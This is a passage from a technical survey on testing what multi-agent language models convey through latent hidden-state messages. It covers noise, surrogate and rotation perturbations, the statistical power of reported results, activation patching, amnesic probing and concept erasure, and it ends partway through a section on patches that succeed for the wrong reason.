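The two studies agree on the direction of every effect for this model on GSM8K, but a mismatched message lowers accuracy by 3.12 points in Cheng and colleagues' results, about half the drop Zhang and Emu found. Repeating Zhang and Emu's procedure on about 800 questions would show whether their larger effect came from the settings or from chance. Testing for equivalence within their 1-point margin would take about 7,700 questions, with one run per question and $q$ at 9%, which is more than the 1,319 in the GSM8K test set.

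## Noise, surrogate messages and rotations

Swapping messages shows whether the receiver benefits from getting the right one, but not which properties of the message it uses. An investigator can test this by destroying one property at a time, such as the mean of the hidden states or the directions in which they point, and measuring the receiver's performance again. If performance drops, the receiver may have needed that property, or the altered message may have disrupted the receiver because it was unlike anything the receiver was trained on.

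### Interlat's perturbations

Du and colleagues damaged Interlat's messages in several ways. Write a message as $L$ hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_L$, each a row of $d$ numbers, with mean and covariance

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(h_t-\mu)^\top(h_t-\mu).$$

| Perturbation | New state $h'_t$ | Keeps | Destroys | What a drop would suggest the receiver needs |
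|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance-shaped noise | $h_t + \lambda\varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ and $\lambda$ = 0.5 or 1 | A blurred copy of each state | Small differences between states | Detail finer than the noise |
| White noise, if added | $h_t + \varepsilon_t$, with $\varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,I)$ | Directions in which states vary a lot | Directions in which they vary little | Faint directions |
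| White noise, if substituted | $\varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0,I)$ | Length | Everything else | More than a message of the right length |
| Gaussian surrogate without the mean | Drawn from $\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$ | Length and, roughly, covariance | Mean, individual states and their order | Any of the three |
| Gaussian surrogate with the mean | Drawn from $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$ | Length and, roughly, mean and covariance | Individual states and their order | Individual states or their order |
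| Random rotation | $\mu + (h_t-\mu)\Sigma^{-1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}$, with $Q$ a random orthogonal matrix | Mean and covariance, exactly | The direction in which each state differs from the mean | Particular directions |

The last column assumes that the damaged message does no harm of its own, which is often false.

White noise has two rows because Du and colleagues' description of it is ambiguous. They list it among the perturbations they add to the message, but they also describe it as a control with the same length, which sounds like a replacement for the message. The difference matters for one of their results.

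Covariance-shaped noise is strongest in the directions where the message's states vary most. In every direction, the original states account for $1/(1+\lambda^2)$ of the resulting variance, which is 80% at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 50% at $\lambda = 1$. White noise has the same variance in every direction. If that variance is 1, the noise adds only 1% to the variance in a direction where the original variance is 100, but adds 100 times the original variance in a direction where it is 0.01.

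The Gaussian surrogates contain more of the original message than their name suggests. One way to draw a state from $\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$ is

$$h'_t = \mu + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L-1}}\sum_{s=1}^{L} z_{ts}\,(h_s-\mu),$$

where the $z_{ts}$ are independent standard normal numbers. Each artificial state is therefore a random blend of the message's real states. The average of the $L$ artificial states stays close to $\mu$, with a covariance of only $\Sigma/L$ around it. A PCA plot of mean-pooled messages, like the one for Interlat, would look almost the same if these surrogates replaced the real messages. If the pooled vector encodes the type of chore, so does the surrogate, and its score is not a baseline for an empty message.

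An investigator can remove what distinguishes one message from another by taking the noise's mean and covariance from many messages at once. Gazzaev and colleagues did something close to this in their study of diffusion language models, using a random control with the same first and second moments as the matched messages in the same round of communication.

### What the rotation preserves

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are $h_t - \mu$, and let $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}$. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the rotated message has the rows of $XA$ as its deviations from $\mu$. The rows of $X$ sum to zero, so the rows of $XA$ do too, and the mean is still $\mu$. The new covariance is

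$$\frac{(XA)^\top XA}{L-1} = A^\top\Sigma A = \Sigma^{1/2}Q^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}Q\,\Sigma^{1/2} = \Sigma^{1/2}Q^\top Q\,\Sigma^{1/2} = \Sigma,$$

because $Q^\top Q = I$ for any orthogonal matrix.

The operation is also reversible:

$$h_t = \mu + (h'_t-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1/2}Q^\top\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

The rotation leaves $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ unchanged, so anyone who has the rotated message can compute them from it and needs only $Q$ to recover the original. If the investigator uses the same $Q$ for every message, the rotation destroys no information, and a drop in performance shows that the receiver depends on particular directions.

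Rotation can mislead a receiver as well as confuse it. Suppose a receiver heats an object when the first coordinate is large and cools it when the second is large. If $\Sigma$ is the identity and $\mu$ is zero, a quarter turn changes $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$. The receiver then cools the object instead of heating it, although a quarter turn back would restore the original message.

The investigator can confirm that the information is still there by training a new adapter on the rotated messages. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the same for all messages, the adapter only has to learn one linear map, $A^{-1}$, and one offset. If the software computes $\Sigma$ separately for each message, the inverse map varies between messages even though $Q$ is fixed, so a linear adapter may fail to recover information that is still present.

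If the software instead draws a fresh $Q$ for each message and discards it, the original directions of the states are permanently lost. The mean and covariance are unchanged, and so are the products $(h_s-\mu)\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\mu)^\top$ for every pair of positions, since $Q$ cancels out of them. Two identical states therefore remain identical. A new adapter could recover only what can be inferred from these unchanged quantities.

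If the receiver gets no further training, a fixed $Q$ and a fresh one give the same score on average over random choices of $Q$. But a single fixed $Q$ may be unusually harmful or harmless, so the investigator should repeat the test with several values of $Q$.

### More dimensions than positions

The proof requires an invertible covariance matrix, and a single Interlat message doesn't have one. Du and colleagues report that 128 hidden states are about 28.8% of a full message, so a full message has about 444 states. Each state of the 7-billion-parameter sender has 3,584 dimensions. The 444 rows of $X$ sum to zero, so at most 443 of them are linearly independent, and $\Sigma = X^\top X/443$ has rank at most 443. At least 3,141 of its eigenvalues are therefore zero, so $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ does not exist.

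A common substitute is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the others at zero. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $r = 443$ directions in which the message varies. The covariance after rotation is then $\Sigma^{1/2}Q^\top P\,Q\,\Sigma^{1/2}$. A random $Q$ favours no direction, so the average of $Q^\top PQ$ is a multiple of the identity, and since its trace must be $r$, that multiple is $r/d$. The expected covariance is therefore

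$$\frac{r}{d}\,\Sigma = \frac{443}{3584}\,\Sigma \approx 0.12\,\Sigma.$$

If Interlat's software used a pseudo-inverse on single messages, the rotated states kept their mean but only about 12% of their variance, or 35% of their standard deviation. Adding a tiny constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ to make it invertible would reduce the variance by almost the same amount. In either case, the test would mostly measure the effect of moving all the states towards their mean.

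The software can avoid this in two ways. It can rotate only within the 443 directions in which the message varies, which preserves the covariance exactly. Or it can estimate the covariance from many messages, since the 3,119 training messages would contain about 1.4 million states. A rotation based on these pooled statistics preserves the mean and covariance of the whole collection but moves the mean of each message, so it could also scramble information about the type of chore, which a rotation based on a single message leaves in place.

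### Rereading Interlat's scores

The table gives the percentage of chores completed. "Seen" and "unseen" are the two evaluation splits of ALFWorld.

| Message | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 0.5B, seen | 0.5B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.14 | 62.19 | 50.48 | 44.03 |
| Matched | 70.48 | 65.42 | 61.19 | 57.46 |
| Mismatched | 61.43 | 61.94 | 53.57 | 47.01 |
| Covariance-shaped noise, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 64.29 | 60.95 | 53.33 | 46.77 |
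| Covariance-shaped noise, $\lambda$ = 1 | 63.81 | 63.68 | 53.10 | 44.53 |
| White noise | 61.90 | 61.19 | 57.38 | 57.21 |
| Gaussian without the mean | 60.00 | 61.94 | 13.81 | 13.18 |
| Gaussian with the mean | 65.71 | 64.93 | 44.52 | 34.33 |
| Random rotation | 57.86 | 63.68 | 59.05 | 51.99 |

Du and colleagues conclude that success depends on both the task-specific information in the message and its inherent structure. They write that the Gaussian surrogates and the rotation reduce accuracy more than a real message from another task does. This is true in only six of the twelve comparisons (three perturbations, two receivers and two splits). In five of the other six, accuracy was higher with the artificial message.

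The differences are also small for the number of chores. There are 140 seen and 134 unseen chores, and each score is an average over three runs, for a total of 420 and 402 attempts. The percentages confirm these counts, since 70.48% is 296 of 420 and 65.42% is 263 of 402. If all the attempts were independent, the difference between the matched and no-message scores on seen chores would have a standard error of

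$$\sqrt{\frac{0.705\times0.295 + 0.621\times0.379}{420}} = 0.032,$$

so a difference would have to exceed about 6.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. The attempts are not independent, because the runs repeat the same chores. In the worst case, where every run gives the same outcome on a chore, the sample is effectively 140 and the threshold rises to 11 points. Comparing the conditions chore by chore would lower the threshold, but this requires the individual outcomes.

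On seen chores, the 7-billion-parameter receiver scored 8.3 points higher with the matched message than with no message, and 9.0 points higher than with a mismatched one. Both differences clear the lower threshold but not the higher one. The Gaussian surrogate with the mean scored 3.6 points above no message and 4.8 below the matched message. Taken at face value, the surrogate retained 15 of the 35 additional successes that the matched message produced over no message, although it kept neither the individual states nor their order. The rotation scored 4.3 points below no message. None of the last three differences reaches the lower threshold.

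On unseen chores, this receiver's nine scores lie within 4.5 points of each other, which is less than the threshold of about 6.6 points for those chores. These results therefore do not show that the matched message raises the receiver's score or that any of the perturbations lowers it.

The pairing effect on seen chores may also partly reflect the separation loss, which, as Cheng and colleagues note, trains sensitivity to mismatch. The scores show little sign that the loss produced the effect by making mismatched messages harmful. With mismatched messages, the larger receiver scores within a point of its no-message score on both splits, and the smaller one scores about three points above its own.

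With white noise, the half-billion-parameter receiver still achieved 29 of the 45 extra successes it gained from matched messages on seen chores, and 53 of the 54 on unseen ones. If the noise replaced the message, this would be strong evidence that much of the small receiver's gain has nothing to do with content. If the software instead added the noise to the message, the noise may have been too weak to matter.

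The small receiver also scored higher with rotated messages than with Gaussian surrogates that keep the mean, by 14.5 points on seen chores and 17.7 on unseen ones. The two scores should have been close, because when a message has fewer states than dimensions, a rotation that preserves the covariance produces states that are statistically very similar to draws from the Gaussian surrogate. The rotated messages probably differed from the surrogates in some other way, possibly through shrinkage towards the mean. Shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger receiver scored 7.9 points lower with rotated messages than with the surrogates on seen chores.

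### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

The half-billion-parameter receiver completes 13.81% of chores with the zero-mean surrogate and 50.48% from its prompt with no message, so missing content alone cannot explain the surrogate's low score. The surrogate score is 47.4 points below the matched score. The system effect, which is the difference between the matched and no-message scores, accounts for 10.7 of those points. The other 36.7 points, more than three quarters of the drop, are harm from the surrogate itself.

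Adding the mean back raised the score to 44.52%, so most of the harm came from removing it. The normalisation layer in Interlat's adapter may explain why. Suppose the mean of a typical message has length 100 and each state differs from it by a vector of length 10. Normalising the state to length 1 shrinks the difference to about 0.1. Without the mean, only the difference remains, and normalisation stretches it to length 1. The receiver then gets variation ten times as large as in training. The larger receiver lost little under the same perturbation, so sensitivity to a missing mean may differ greatly between receivers.

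In a more extreme test, Cheng and colleagues replaced the sender's key-value cache in LatentMAS with random Gaussian numbers. They centred and scaled these numbers to match the real cache, treating each example, each layer, and keys and values separately. The table compares the results with those for the other conditions, including a cache of zeros.

| Accuracy (%) | No message | Matched | Mismatched | Zeroed | Random |
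|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 92.36 | 90.76 | 89.24 | 92.00 | 1.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 93.04 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 92.96 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 96.64 | 96.60 | 96.96 | 96.24 | 0.12 |
| MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 64.20 | 75.20 | 74.80 | 60.52 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-Nemo-12B | – | 79.20 | 80.32 | 1.08 | 1.32 |

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B solved two of 2,500 problems with the random cache, 93.6 points below its accuracy with the matched cache. The system effect is only 0.64 points and the pairing effect is zero, so an investigator who compared only the matched and random caches might wrongly attribute the difference to the content of the message. Cheng and colleagues soundly use the random cache only to confirm that their intervention reaches the receiver's computation.

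The attention mechanism probably accounts for the contrast between zeros and random numbers in the Qwen models. A key of zeros has a score of 0 with every query. If $m$ such positions precede the receiver's own positions, which have scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the output of attention is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{m + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The zeros scale the output down but add nothing to it. Random keys can match a query by chance, which mixes random values into the model's hidden states. Mistral-Nemo-12B fails almost completely with zeros, so scaling the output down may be enough on its own to break a receiver.

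A cache can also have the right overall mean and variance and still be very unusual. Suppose each key has 128 coordinates, of which 127 have variance 1 and one has variance 1,000. The average variance is 8.8. A surrogate that matches only this average gives every ordinary coordinate almost nine times its natural variance and reduces the variance of the large one from 1,000 to 8.8.

Cheng and colleagues found similar damage in a channel they built. One model drafted answers to 200 questions, and a second model, the critic, decided whether to keep or replace each draft. Their software inserted sixteen vectors encoding a signal from the first model before the critic's context. They measured the number of wrong drafts the critic corrected minus the number of right drafts it spoiled. The result was +1 without insertion, −4 with the same signal as text, −36 with the vectors and −46 with vectors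 from other examples. Sixteen embeddings of random tokens also gave −46. Each of these embeddings had appeared in the critic's training, so a message can be disruptive even when all its parts are familiar. Part of the damage came from the format of the critic's output. With the random embeddings, it gave a readable decision in only about three quarters of cases, and unreadable decisions counted as wrong.

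### Noise curves

Testing one noise strength gives only one point on the curve of performance against noise, so the investigator tests many, starting well below the level that visibly harms performance. The curve shows how much noise the receiver tolerates, how quickly performance then falls, and whether it levels off at the no-message score or keeps falling below it.

Du and colleagues tested only two strengths of covariance-shaped noise, which gives only part of such a curve. On seen chores, the larger receiver's score fell from 70.48% to 64.29% at half strength and to 63.81% at full strength. The smaller receiver's fell from 61.19% to 53.33% and then to 53.10%. Nearly all the loss had occurred by half strength, so the informative part of the curve lies between 0 and 0.5, where they have no measurements.

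Du and colleagues also shortened the message in steps, which damages it without altering the remaining states. On seen chores, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen receiver completed 67.86% with a tenth of the states, which keeps about two thirds of the gain over no message. With half the states it completed 72.14%, slightly more than with the full message. They interpret this as an optimal level of compression, but the difference is seven successes out of 420.

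Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. Its score fell from 70.71% to 60.09% when it lost the first tenth of its states, below the 63.57% it scored with no message. With only a tenth of the states left, it scored 64.91%. If the lost states had contained vital information, removing more should not have helped. The run-to-run spreads of one to three points are too small to easily explain the initial fall, but a receiver that handles incomplete messages badly could produce it.

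Noise added independently at each position is a weak test of information spread over the whole message, because averaging the 444 states shrinks the noise's standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{444}$, or about 21. For example, if every state shifts slightly in the same direction when the chore involves heating, the shift is still clear in the average at $\lambda = 1$. Adding the same noise vector to every position would blur such a feature. Comparing the two kinds of noise would help show whether the receiver uses individual states or an overall property of the message.

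Noise curves should also include mismatched messages. If $u(\cdot)$ is the average score and the same noise is added to both kinds of message, the pairing effect at strength $\lambda$ is

$$\tau(\lambda) = u(m_i + \lambda\varepsilon) - u(m_{\pi(i)} + \lambda\varepsilon),$$

where $m_i$ is the matched message and $m_{\pi(i)}$ comes from the donor example. Disruption lowers both terms, so a fall in $\tau$ is better evidence of lost content than a fall in the matched score alone. It is not conclusive, because a badly disrupted receiver fails with either message and $\tau$ then shrinks whatever the noise has done to the content.

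### Sensitivity to very small changes

Very small perturbations keep the message close to the real one, so they are less likely to disrupt the receiver. They rarely change an answer, so the investigator measures the change in the receiver's next-token distribution instead. For a small change $\delta$ to the message, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after is approximately

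$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of the receiver's token scores with respect to the message, and $p$ is its vector of token probabilities. For noise of strength $\lambda$ and covariance $C$, the expected divergence is $\tfrac12\lambda^2\operatorname{tr}(GC)$. Doubling $\lambda$ should quadruple the divergence. If it does not, the noise is too strong for this approximation.

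Comparing covariance-shaped noise with white noise of the same total variance shows whether the receiver is most sensitive where messages actually vary. For a change to one hidden state, the ratio of the two expected divergences is

$$R = \frac{d\,\operatorname{tr}(G\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}(G)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

Suppose states have only two coordinates, with variances 9 and 1. If the receiver responds only to the first, $R$ is 1.8. If it responds only to the second, $R$ is 0.2, and most of the variation in the message has no effect on the receiver. $R$ measures how much the receiver depends on the message, not whether the message's specific content benefits it.

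### Research on interventions inside a single model

Researchers who study how language models work internally face the same difficulty. In *activation patching*, they overwrite an internal vector while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Grant, Han and colleagues examined three common interventions of this general kind in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), and found that all three move vectors away from their natural distribution. They note that Zhang and Nanda (2024) had already explored the issue indirectly, through attention patterns under Gaussian noise.

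Even combining two natural vectors can produce an unnatural one. Grant and colleagues give the example of vectors that fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Splicing part of one latent message into another carries the same risk.

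Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. A change $v$ is harmless to a layer with weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$, because then $W(h+v) = Wh$. Likewise, a receiver can appear robust to noise only because an adapter maps that noise to zero. Pernicious divergence activates pathways that the model does not use on natural inputs, so the output may match the investigator's prediction for the wrong reason.

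A natural safeguard is to measure how far the altered vector lies from real ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this for reward models with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)},$$

and by default flags vectors with $D > 2$. The threshold cannot be carried over directly to hidden states. The average of $D^2$ over natural vectors equals the number of dimensions, so in 3,584 dimensions a typical natural vector has a $D$ of about 60. And even with a suitable threshold, the check would pass Gaussian surrogates, which have the same mean and covariance as real states by design. The surrogate with the mean still pushed Interlat's small receiver 9.7 points below its no-message score on unseen chores.

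Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such distance checks. In four language models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every prompt in their benchmark but could become active under intervention. They ran about 1.4 million interventions, switching the pathways off each time to see whether a success depended on them. A useful distance measure should give higher values to successes that relied on a planted pathway than to those that didn't. In a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures ranked a random pair, one success of each kind, correctly with a probability of only 0.21 to 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Successes through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to the natural vectors.

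Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the layers after the intervention. They reran the model with each later neuron confined to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the check identified wrong-mechanism successes with a probability of 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the probability fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

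An investigator could adapt this check to latent messages by recording the range of each receiver neuron's activity on matched messages, then keeping the neuron within that range when the receiver gets a surrogate. If performance recovers, abnormal activity caused at least part of the drop. If it doesn't, the neurons may still be active in an abnormal combination, even though each is within its recorded range.

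### Choosing perturbations and reading the scores

A good perturbation changes one property and leaves the rest intact. Interlat's tests do not include the simplest example, shuffling the order of the hidden states. Shuffling leaves each state, the mean and the covariance unchanged, so a drop in task performance would suggest that the order matters. In a key-value cache, the keys usually also encode positions, so the software would have to adjust them after shuffling. The Gaussian surrogates and the rotation alter the states themselves, so they are better used later.

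Before running the receiver, the investigator should compute the mean, covariance and typical length of the altered states, both before and after the adapter. This would reveal an accidental loss of variance, such as a pseudo-inverse can cause. The report should also state whether the statistics come from one message or many, and whether each message gets its own random draw.

The most direct test for disruption is to let the receiver adapt to the altered messages. The investigator trains one new adapter on altered messages and another on intact ones for the same length of time, then compares their scores on new tasks. If the scores are similar, the altered messages still contained what the receiver needed. If a gap remains, the alteration probably removed something useful, unless the adapter is too simple to recover it.

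Each score should be compared with the matched, mismatched and no-message scores. The table applies when the matched message clearly beats no message. Otherwise, there is no benefit for a perturbation to remove, and a drop in score mainly reflects harm from the perturbation.

| Score with the damaged message | What it supports |
|---|---|
| About the same as matched | The receiver does not need what the perturbation destroyed, or the damage was too weak to reach it |
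| Between matched and none | Part of the benefit survived, or a larger part survived and some harm offset it |
| About the same as none | The net benefit is gone, through lost content or through harm that cancels what survived |
| Clearly below none | The damaged message harms or misleads the receiver, so the drop from matched overstates the value of the content |

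## Changing one fact in a message and predicting the answer

Many kinds of damage lower a receiver's score, so a drop in accuracy does not show what the receiver lost. In a stricter test, the investigator changes one fact in the message and predicts the receiver's new answer. Suppose an egg is in the fridge and only the sender has that information. If the investigator edits the message so that it encodes the cabinet instead, a receiver that uses this fact should open the cabinet.

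With ten containers in the room, damage that makes the receiver choose at random cuts its accuracy to 10%, which might look like strong evidence that it needed the message. But the same damage leads it to the cabinet only one time in ten. A damaged receiver may also favour one answer, for instance by opening the cabinet whatever the message contains. To allow for this, the investigator makes edits towards several targets and computes, for each target $t$,

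$$P(\text{answer } t \mid \text{edit towards } t) - P(\text{answer } t \mid \text{edit towards another target}).$$

This difference is 0 for a receiver that always opens the cabinet and 1 for one that follows every edit. The effect also appeared, unplanned, in the cache audit by Cheng and colleagues, where receivers given mismatched messages often chose the donor example's answer.

### Three tasks for diffusion-model agents

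Gazzaev and colleagues ran the test deliberately. Their agents are diffusion language models, which start from a masked answer and revise it over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Each agent has a private text and its own draft. A trained encoder compresses the sender's hidden states into four vectors of 128 numbers each. In the smaller model, Tiny-A2D, a second trained module adds the message to the receiver's hidden state. In the larger one, Dream-7B, the second module turns the message into four artificial embeddings and places them before the receiver's input. Both language models stay frozen.

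| Accuracy (%) | No message | Matched | Mismatched | One late exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains, Tiny-A2D | 8.6 | 72.9 | 9.3 | – |
| Slot and code, Dream-7B | 9.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Science questions (QASC), Dream-7B | 72.6 | 80.8 | 46.8 | 87.8 |

In the first task, the receiver must follow a chain of two to four lookups, and the facts it needs are split between the agents. The 2,000 test examples come in pairs that give the receiver the same text but differ in one of the sender's facts and in the correct answer. Changing the sender's fact changed the receiver's answer in 89.4% of examples and produced the new correct answer in 72.9%.

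The second figure equals the matched accuracy, probably because giving an example its partner's fact recreates the partner's matched run, so both figures measure the same thing. The pairs still support a stronger conclusion than accuracy alone. If the receiver is right in 72.9% of runs, it must be right on both members of at least 45.8% of pairs. A receiver that ignored the message would give both members the same answer, apart from random variation, and could get only one right.

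The second task needs a request and a reply. One agent knows which of ten slots to look up, and the other has the table of codes. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed the relevant table entry, the first agent gave the new code in every example. With a single late exchange, the first agent performed near chance, because the agent with the table had not yet received the request when it computed its message.

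QASC consists of science questions with eight options, and each agent got one of the two facts needed for the answer. Only 8.2 points of the 34.0-point pairing effect are a benefit over no message, and the other 25.8 are the harm, discussed earlier, from donors with a different answer. A single late exchange did better than four earlier ones. Gazzaev and colleagues suggest that exchanging unfinished states disturbs each agent's work on its own evidence. They report no mismatched score for the late exchange, so its 15.2-point gain over no message cannot be divided in the same way. They also do not report a fact substitution on QASC.

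The adapters learned to carry these facts under direct supervision. For Dream-7B, an auxiliary classifier trained the encoder to preserve the requested slot, the code or, on QASC, the answer label. A QASC message might therefore contain little more than the sender's choice among eight options, which takes three bits. For Tiny-A2D, training included a term that made messages distinguish between alternative sender facts. The study is good evidence that a small continuous message can deliver a named fact that the receiver acts on. It does not establish that messages do the same in a system such as LatentMAS, which was not trained to carry particular facts.

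### Restoring part of a matched message

Changing the sender's input alters the whole message, so it does not show which part of the message carries the fact. Zhang and Emu propose a way to find that part, but they report no results from it. The investigator starts with a mismatched message, copies selected components of the matched message into it, and measures how far the receiver's preference moves back toward what it was with the matched message. A component might be a range of positions in a sequence of hidden states, or one layer's keys in one part of a cache.

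Let $\mathrm{LD}$ be the difference between the log-probabilities that the receiver gives to two answers, for example the correct one and the donor's. The normalised score for a set of components $C$ is

$$\mathrm{NLD}(C) = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}(C)} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{mismatched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{matched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{mismatched}}}.$$

If the difference is −1 with the mismatched message, 3 with the matched one and 2 after restoration, the score is $3/4$. Restoring everything must give a score of exactly 1, so running that case is a way to check the code. The score is meaningless when the matched and mismatched messages lead to nearly the same preference, because the denominator is then close to zero. Zhang and Emu compute it only when the denominator exceeds the variation between repeated identical runs.

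The scores of separate components need not add up to 1. Suppose the receiver uses keys to find the right position and reads the fact from the value stored there. If only the keys are restored, it finds the right position but reads the donor's fact, and if only the values are restored, the right fact is present but the receiver attends elsewhere. Keys and values can therefore each score 0 alone but 1 together. If instead two positions contain the same fact and either is enough, each scores 1. This redundancy is likely in a cache, since every position after a fact can attend to it and store a copy. The investigator should therefore also replace components of the matched message with the donor's, to find out which ones the receiver needs.

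If the donor is a different problem, a restored component may bring back many facts at once, and its positions may not line up with the donor's. It is cleaner to run the sender twice on inputs that differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, because any restoration effect then comes from that word.

### Erasing what a probe found

A probe finds directions in the message that predict a variable. *Amnesic probing* removes those directions and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied it to BERT, an earlier language model, in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's vectors, projected the vectors onto the directions the classifier ignored, and trained a new classifier on the result. They repeated this until no classifier did much better than always guessing the most common label,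 then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly because each word was visible in its input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
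| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not reduce word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property reduced word accuracy.

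In the first row, removing dependency relations lowered word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but removing as many random directions lowered it by 82, because either removal takes out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. The drop is therefore weak evidence for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency relations matter for word prediction. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%. The evidence for part of speech is much stronger, because removing its directions lowered accuracy far more than removing as many random ones.

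Their second control gives the model back the erased label and retrains the layers that follow. If performance recovers, the loss of that property can explain the damage. Performance recovered for part of speech but only to 73.78% for dependency relations, so erasing those relations had also removed other useful information. For a latent message, the same control would append the type of chore to the erased message and retrain the adapter.

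*LEACE* (2023) reduces such collateral damage by calculating the erasure in one step. It prevents every linear classifier from detecting the variable, and among affine maps that do so it changes the vectors least. In a repeat of amnesic probing, it removed 17 dimensions where the iterative method removed 360. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the messages, $\mu$ their mean, and $\Sigma_{xz}$ their covariance with the variable. The erased message is

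$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+} (x - \mu),$$

where $^+$ marks the pseudo-inverse and $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $(\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}\Sigma_{xz}$. Because $P$ leaves those columns unchanged, the covariance between $r(x)$ and the variable is $\Sigma_{xz} - \Sigma_{xz} = 0$. For a variable with two values, the formula removes a single direction.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that non-linear predictors may still recover an erased concept, and a receiver is a non-linear predictor. For example, a coordinate might always be 0 for cooling chores and be either 3 or −3, equally often, for heating chores. Its average is then 0 for both types, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, and the formula removes nothing. A non-linear predictor could still identify the type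 every time from the coordinate's absolute value.

Erasure that uses each message's true label can add information, as EleutherAI's blog post about this variant, *oracle leace*, warns. Suppose a coordinate is 1 in 60% of heating messages and 40% of cooling messages, and 0 in the rest, so it supports only a weak guess about the type. Subtracting each type's average makes both averages zero. But the coordinate is now 0.4 or −0.6 for heating and 0.6 or −0.4 for cooling, so any one value reveals the type with certainty. An investigator who erased a fact this way could find that the receiver used it better than before.

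### Swapping a fact along one direction

Swapping a fact in a message for another value lets us predict which answer the receiver will give, while erasing the fact only lets us predict that something will get worse. We can make the swap by doubling the subtracted term in the erasure formula, which reverses the message's covariance with the variable instead of cancelling it. *MidSteer* (2026) sets this reversal as the condition for switching a concept. If heating and cooling are equally common, the average heating message moves to where the average cooling message was, so the receiver should cool the object.

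An *interchange intervention* takes the new value from a real message. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the general method, in which a model processes a *base* input while part of its internal state takes the value it would have for a *source* input. With a base message $m_b$, a source message $m_s$ and a unit vector $v$ thought to encode the action, the edited message is

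$$m_b + \big(v^\top m_s - v^\top m_b\big)\,v.$$

The investigator also writes a simple causal model of the task and makes the corresponding swap in it. Suppose the base message is about heating an egg, the source message is about cooling a potato, and the receiver's prompt mentions neither. Replacing only the action in the base message with the source's action should make the receiver cool an egg. This is a demanding prediction because the receiver cannot fulfill it by following just one of the original messages. *PLOT* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the fraction of base and source pairs for which the model's output agrees with the causal model's.

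The direction a probe finds may predict the action without affecting the receiver. *Distributed alignment search* therefore trains the direction $v$ to make the edited outputs match the causal model's. This makes success more likely but less informative, since training may find any direction that produces the desired answer.

### Patches that succeed for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the danger with a tiny network. It computes three hidden values from an input $x$, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first hidden value never affects the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*. Only the third carries the input to the output.

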